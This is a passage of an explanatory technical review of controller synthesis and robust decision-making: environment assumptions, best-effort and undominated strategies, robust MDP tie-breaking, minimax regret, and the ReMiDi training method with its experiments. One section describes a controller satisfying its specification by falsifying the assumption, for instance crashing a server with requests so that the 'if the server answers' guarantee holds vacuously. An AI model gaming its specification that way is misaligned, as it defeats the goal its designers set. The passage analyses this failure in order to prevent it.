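### Assuming that the server answers

The developer could instead assume that the server eventually answers. This removes the silent server from the class of environments, so the controller can have a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. A best-effort controller doesn't need this assumption, but it may have no guarantee.

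Choosing the assumption is hard. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes a component that must eventually grant every request, but must not issue a grant immediately after a cancel signal or another grant. If the client sends the cancel signal at every step, the component can't grant every request. Assuming that the client never cancels would solve this, but the component could then ignore the signal. Assuming that there are infinitely many steps at which the client doesn't cancel restricts the client even when it has made no requests. A better assumption is that, after each request, the client eventually either goes a step without cancelling or gets its grant.

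Chatterjee and colleagues wanted a program to find the weakest assumption that makes a task achievable, but they show that there is sometimes no single weakest one. Their method first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make a move infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances. Finding the smallest sufficient set of these conditions is NP-hard, but it is easier to find a sufficient set from which no condition can be dropped.

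A controller may also satisfy its specification by making the assumption false. Developers usually write the specification as "if the assumption holds, the goal is met", which is true whenever the assumption fails. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured, and then injures one of them.

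In their technical example, a controller must grant each request at the next step. The specification assumes that the client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the client must either stop asking or repeat itself. Either breaks the assumption, so the controller still meets its specification.

The server example has the same problem if a flood of requests would crash the server permanently. A controller that has to succeed only if the server answers every request could meet that requirement by crashing the server. Best-effort synthesis rules this out when the goal is to get an answer, because the server can't give one after it crashes.

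Assumptions also leave the controller's behaviour unspecified when they fail. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a controller built to this specification may stop serving planes altogether.

The two approaches can be combined. De Giacomo and colleagues compare strategies only across environments that satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. The controller therefore can't make the assumption false, and it can still use dominance to choose a strategy when none guarantees success. But this requires an assumption that the environment can satisfy without the controller's cooperation. The assumption that a server answers every request doesn't qualify if the controller can crash the server by sending too many.

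### Undominated but reckless

When the goal is simply to succeed, a best-effort strategy guarantees success whenever any strategy can. With numerical payoffs, its guarantee can be much worse than another strategy's. For example, over L1 and L2 alone, A is best-effort but guarantees only 0.2, while B guarantees 0.5.

In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) find the same problem in games where a robot must reach a goal at the lowest total cost while another agent may interfere. In one example, a route costs at most 10 and always reaches the goal. A second route costs 1 if the other agent cooperates, but otherwise the robot may never arrive. No strategy dominates taking the second route, because none does as well when the other agent cooperates.

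Muvvala and colleagues therefore add the requirement that a strategy must guarantee reaching the goal whenever that is possible. An undominated strategy that meets this requirement always exists, although in general the robot may need to remember how it reached its current position. One simple way to find such a strategy is to choose, from those with the best worst case, one with the best best case. At least one strategy chosen this way needs no memory.

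In a simulated grid, the robot could guarantee reaching its goal only if it was allowed 12 moves. With only 5 moves, it could not guarantee this, but it still had undominated strategies that reached the goal if the other agent stayed out of the way.

### Breaking ties in robust Markov decision processes

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use dominance to break ties. They look for a policy that has the highest guarantee over the uncertainty set and that no other policy dominates.

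Their example has two states. In state 1, the agent chooses between a slow action, which moves it to state 2 with probability ξ, and a fast action, which does so with probability 2ξ. Each step in state 2 pays 1, after which the agent has a 50% chance of returning to state 1. The analyst knows only that ξ is between 0 and 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected payoffs from state 1 are:

| ξ | Always slow | Always fast |
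|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

At ξ = 0 the agent never leaves state 1, so this environment works like D and every policy has a guarantee of 0. But only the policy that always chooses the fast action is best-effort.

There is always a maximin policy that no other policy dominates. For a finite class, one example is a maximin policy with the highest average payoff among the maximin policies, where the average gives every environment positive weight. Any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a worst-case payoff, so it would also be maximin, but its average would be higher, which is a contradiction. Abate and colleagues prove existence for infinite uncertainty sets in which the adversary chooses separately in each state.

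Their algorithm narrows the choice in up to four steps:

1. Find the policies with the highest guarantee.
2. If more than one remains, keep those that earn the most under the most favourable transition probabilities.
3. If more than one still remains, keep those whose payoff rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. If necessary, keep those whose payoff falls most slowly as the probabilities start to move back from the best case.

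If step 2 leaves one policy, no other policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would also have reached step 2 and earned at least as much there. The slopes matter because, when only one state's transition probabilities vary, a policy's payoff along the line between the two extremes is a ratio of two linear functions, so two policies with equal payoffs and slopes at both ends have equal payoffs all along the line. Abate and colleagues prove that the remaining policies are best-effort, with special treatment for cases where the line runs only along the edge of the uncertainty set.

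One test of the method used a slippery grid. For each direction, the agent had one action with a fixed probability of slipping and another whose probability of slipping was uncertain but never higher than the first's. The two actions had the same worst case, but the uncertain one could only be better. PRISM, a widely used analysis program, chose the better action in 21% to 90% of the states, depending largely on which action came first in the model. With step 2 added, it chose the better action in every state. On a grid with 10,000 states, adding step 2 increased the running time from about 50 seconds to about 57. In a separate test with 900 states, it increased the time from about 163 seconds to 274, while using slopes instead took about 172.

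Step 2 is surprisingly optimistic for an analysis that starts from the worst case. In the worked table with D, every policy has a guarantee of 0, and step 2 selects A because A earns 1.0 in L1. It would still select A if A earned nothing in L2.

Beukman and colleagues describe a more cautious rule called *leximin*. If two policies have the same worst payoff, leximin compares their second-worst payoffs, then their third-worst, and so on. It selects B over A because B's second-worst payoff is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. If lotteries are allowed, it selects the lottery that plays A with probability 1/9, which was the maximin policy before D was added.

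A payoff-constant environment such as D can stay in a finite class without affecting any leximin comparison. The comparison depends on the lowest payoff that the two policies receive in different numbers of environments, and D adds one to each policy's count of 0s. Leximin is harder to apply to an infinite class, which may have no second-worst environment.

All these methods depend on exact ties. If N, the almost hopeless partner, replaces D, then B has a better worst case than A, so there is no tie to break. Abate and colleagues suggest that future work apply the best-effort test to policies whose guarantees are close to the highest.

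### A bonus stage that may never come

Policies can also tie because they differ only in situations that never arise in the worst case, as with the dollar that the agent might never win. For example, a bonus stage might occur with an unknown probability p, and in it a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. If p can be 0, planning to take the good action and planning to take the bad one both guarantee an expected reward of 0, so they tie. If p must be at least some ε > 0, the good plan guarantees ε and the bad plan guarantees 0, so the tie disappears however small ε is.

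A refinement called subagent perfect minimax applies this idea to every possible history. It uses the same setting as *minimax forecasting*, where the environment doesn't react to the agent. The definition works as follows:

1. List some of the histories of observations that at least one environment allows.
2. Keep only the environments in which each listed history has at least a small chance of following from the one before it.
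3. Find a maximin policy for those environments.
4. Let the minimum chances shrink towards 0, and see which policy the maximin policies approach.
5. Extend the list until it covers every possible history, and take the limit again.

Such a policy always exists and is still maximin for the original class, so an agent that uses it keeps its original guarantee.

Subagent perfect minimax can be more selective than dominance. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B in the bonus stage without knowing whether it faces L1 or L2. Dominance allows A, B and every lottery between them. Subagent perfect minimax selects the lottery that plays A with probability 1/9, because the agent's guarantee is the minimum chance of reaching the bonus stage times what the policy guarantees from there.

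It is less decisive in the original table. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and a single observation then reveals whether the environment was L1, L2 or D. The adversary sets the probabilities of the three, but must give L1 and L2 at least their minimum probabilities. It gives the rest to D. If both minimums are ε, A scores 1.2ε and B scores 1.1ε. If the minimum for L2 is raised to 2ε, A scores 1.4ε and B scores 1.7ε.

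The definition allows any minimum chances that shrink to 0, so it accepts both A and B but rejects C. The minimum chances act as a prior over the environments where the choice matters. An analyst who wants a definite answer has to choose these chances.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Minimax regret can also leave large parts of a policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the agent faces one of N locks, each with a different key. It can't tell the locks apart and has one attempt. Opening the lock earns 1. As with the combination locks, under any policy at least one lock opens with probability 1/N or less, so the largest regret is at least 1 − 1/N. Picking a key uniformly at random achieves this bound.

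With ten locks, an agent that picks keys at random has a largest regret of 0.9. If the class also includes a maze that the agent can recognise and that earns 0.8 when solved, standing still in the maze has a regret of 0.8. The agent's largest regret is therefore 0.9 whether or not it solves the maze. Unlike the class with combination locks of every length, this class still has a definite best way to deal with the locks, but the minimax regret criterion ranks solving the maze and standing still equally.

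Dominance favours solving the maze, since doing so does not worsen the agent's performance on the locks. But the agent may never learn to solve it, because an adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing locks. Beukman and colleagues call regret that no policy can remove *irreducible*, and the resulting halt in learning *regret stagnation*.

One example uses T-shaped mazes in which the agent can't see whether the goal is on the left or the right. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so its largest regret is at least 1. It can earn at most 0.9 in an ordinary maze. The adversary therefore ends up choosing each type of T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze.

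### Refining minimax regret

The refinement that Beukman and colleagues propose deals with the environments in stages:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which environments the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix what the policy does after every history it could encounter in those environments.
3. Let a new adversary choose from the remaining environments, and minimise the largest regret there by changing only what the policy does after other histories.
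4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversaries have used every environment.

In the lock example, the first stage fixes the random choice of key, and the next stage teaches the agent to solve the maze.

Regret in the environments from earlier stages can't change, because the agent behaves as before in them. The largest regret in the remaining environments can't increase, because the agent could always keep its previous policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy. Beukman and colleagues also prove that the policy is optimal after every history it can reach, given some beliefs about the environment that are updated by Bayes's rule.

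Minimising the largest regret afresh after every observation can make the agent abandon a good plan, as simple conditioning did with sets of environments. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible environments, and a signal identifies the right one 99% of the time. The agent then bets $100 on which one it is in. Following the signal earns $98 on average in both, for a regret of $2.

An agent that restarts its analysis after seeing the signal would choose its bet by tossing a coin, earning an average of 0 with a regret of 100. The staged method avoids this mistake because either signal can occur in either environment, so the first stage determines what the agent does after each signal.

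Fixing behaviour has a drawback when environments share histories. Suppose the locks and the maze look the same until after the agent's first move. With the locks, the agent has a 10% chance of opening one if it goes left and a 9.9% chance if it goes right. The maze can be solved only by going right. The refinement always goes left, losing 0.8 in the maze to avoid an extra regret of 0.001 with the locks.

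### Levers, mazes and robots

Beukman and colleagues built a training method called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. It fills several stores with high-regret environments, one store at a time, and rejects any environment that the agent couldn't distinguish from one in an earlier store. They compared it with robust prioritised level replay, which uses a single store. They calculated regret exactly where they could, so that estimation errors wouldn't hide the problem.

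In one game, the agent chose one of 64 levers. When the correct lever was visible, choosing it earned 1 and choosing any other lost 1. When it was hidden, the gains and losses were ten times as large. Guessing when the lever was hidden had an average payoff of about −9.7, so its regret was about 19.7. When the lever was visible, even choosing wrongly every time had a regret of only 2.

Both methods trained agents that are equally good by the standard of minimax regret. When the lever was hidden, both agents guessed correctly about one time in 64, which is the best any policy can do. When the lever was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly, while the other agent chose almost at random.

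A test with simulated robots had a similar design. In some environments the robot had to walk while a disturbance altered its movements. In others it had to guess a hidden action, with 10,000 points at stake. After training, the researchers measured how well the robots walked without disturbances:

| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust prioritised level replay | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
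| Payoff-minimising adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The first two methods trained mainly on the guessing task. Switching from payoff to regret made little difference here, because the guessing task has both the lowest payoffs and the highest regret.

ReMiDi also did better in mazes, including in an experiment where the adversary could blindfold the agent. Ordinary regret training used almost only blindfolded mazes, but its agent still learned to solve many of the normal test mazes. Stagnation is therefore less harmful when the skills the agent practises are useful elsewhere.

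The researchers designed all these tests to include a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well in every environment. Inexact estimates of regret can also help by accident, because they lead the adversary to choose a wider range of environments. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

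ReMiDi's guarantee requires each stage to reach an equilibrium, but in practice the researchers trained each stage for a fixed number of steps. The full procedure could need as many stages as there are environments, but the maze experiments used four. The method also requires knowing which histories the agent could encounter in the environments from earlier stages. The researchers could calculate these histories exactly in their tests, but in more complicated settings a program would have to learn to identify them.

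Beukman and colleagues suggest moving towards a leximin version of regret, which would compare policies by their second-largest regret when their largest regrets are equal. Unlike the staged method, it could use differences between environments that the agent can't tell apart. But it would still give absolute priority to the largest regret, so the policy it selects would also go left in the example with the locks and the maze.
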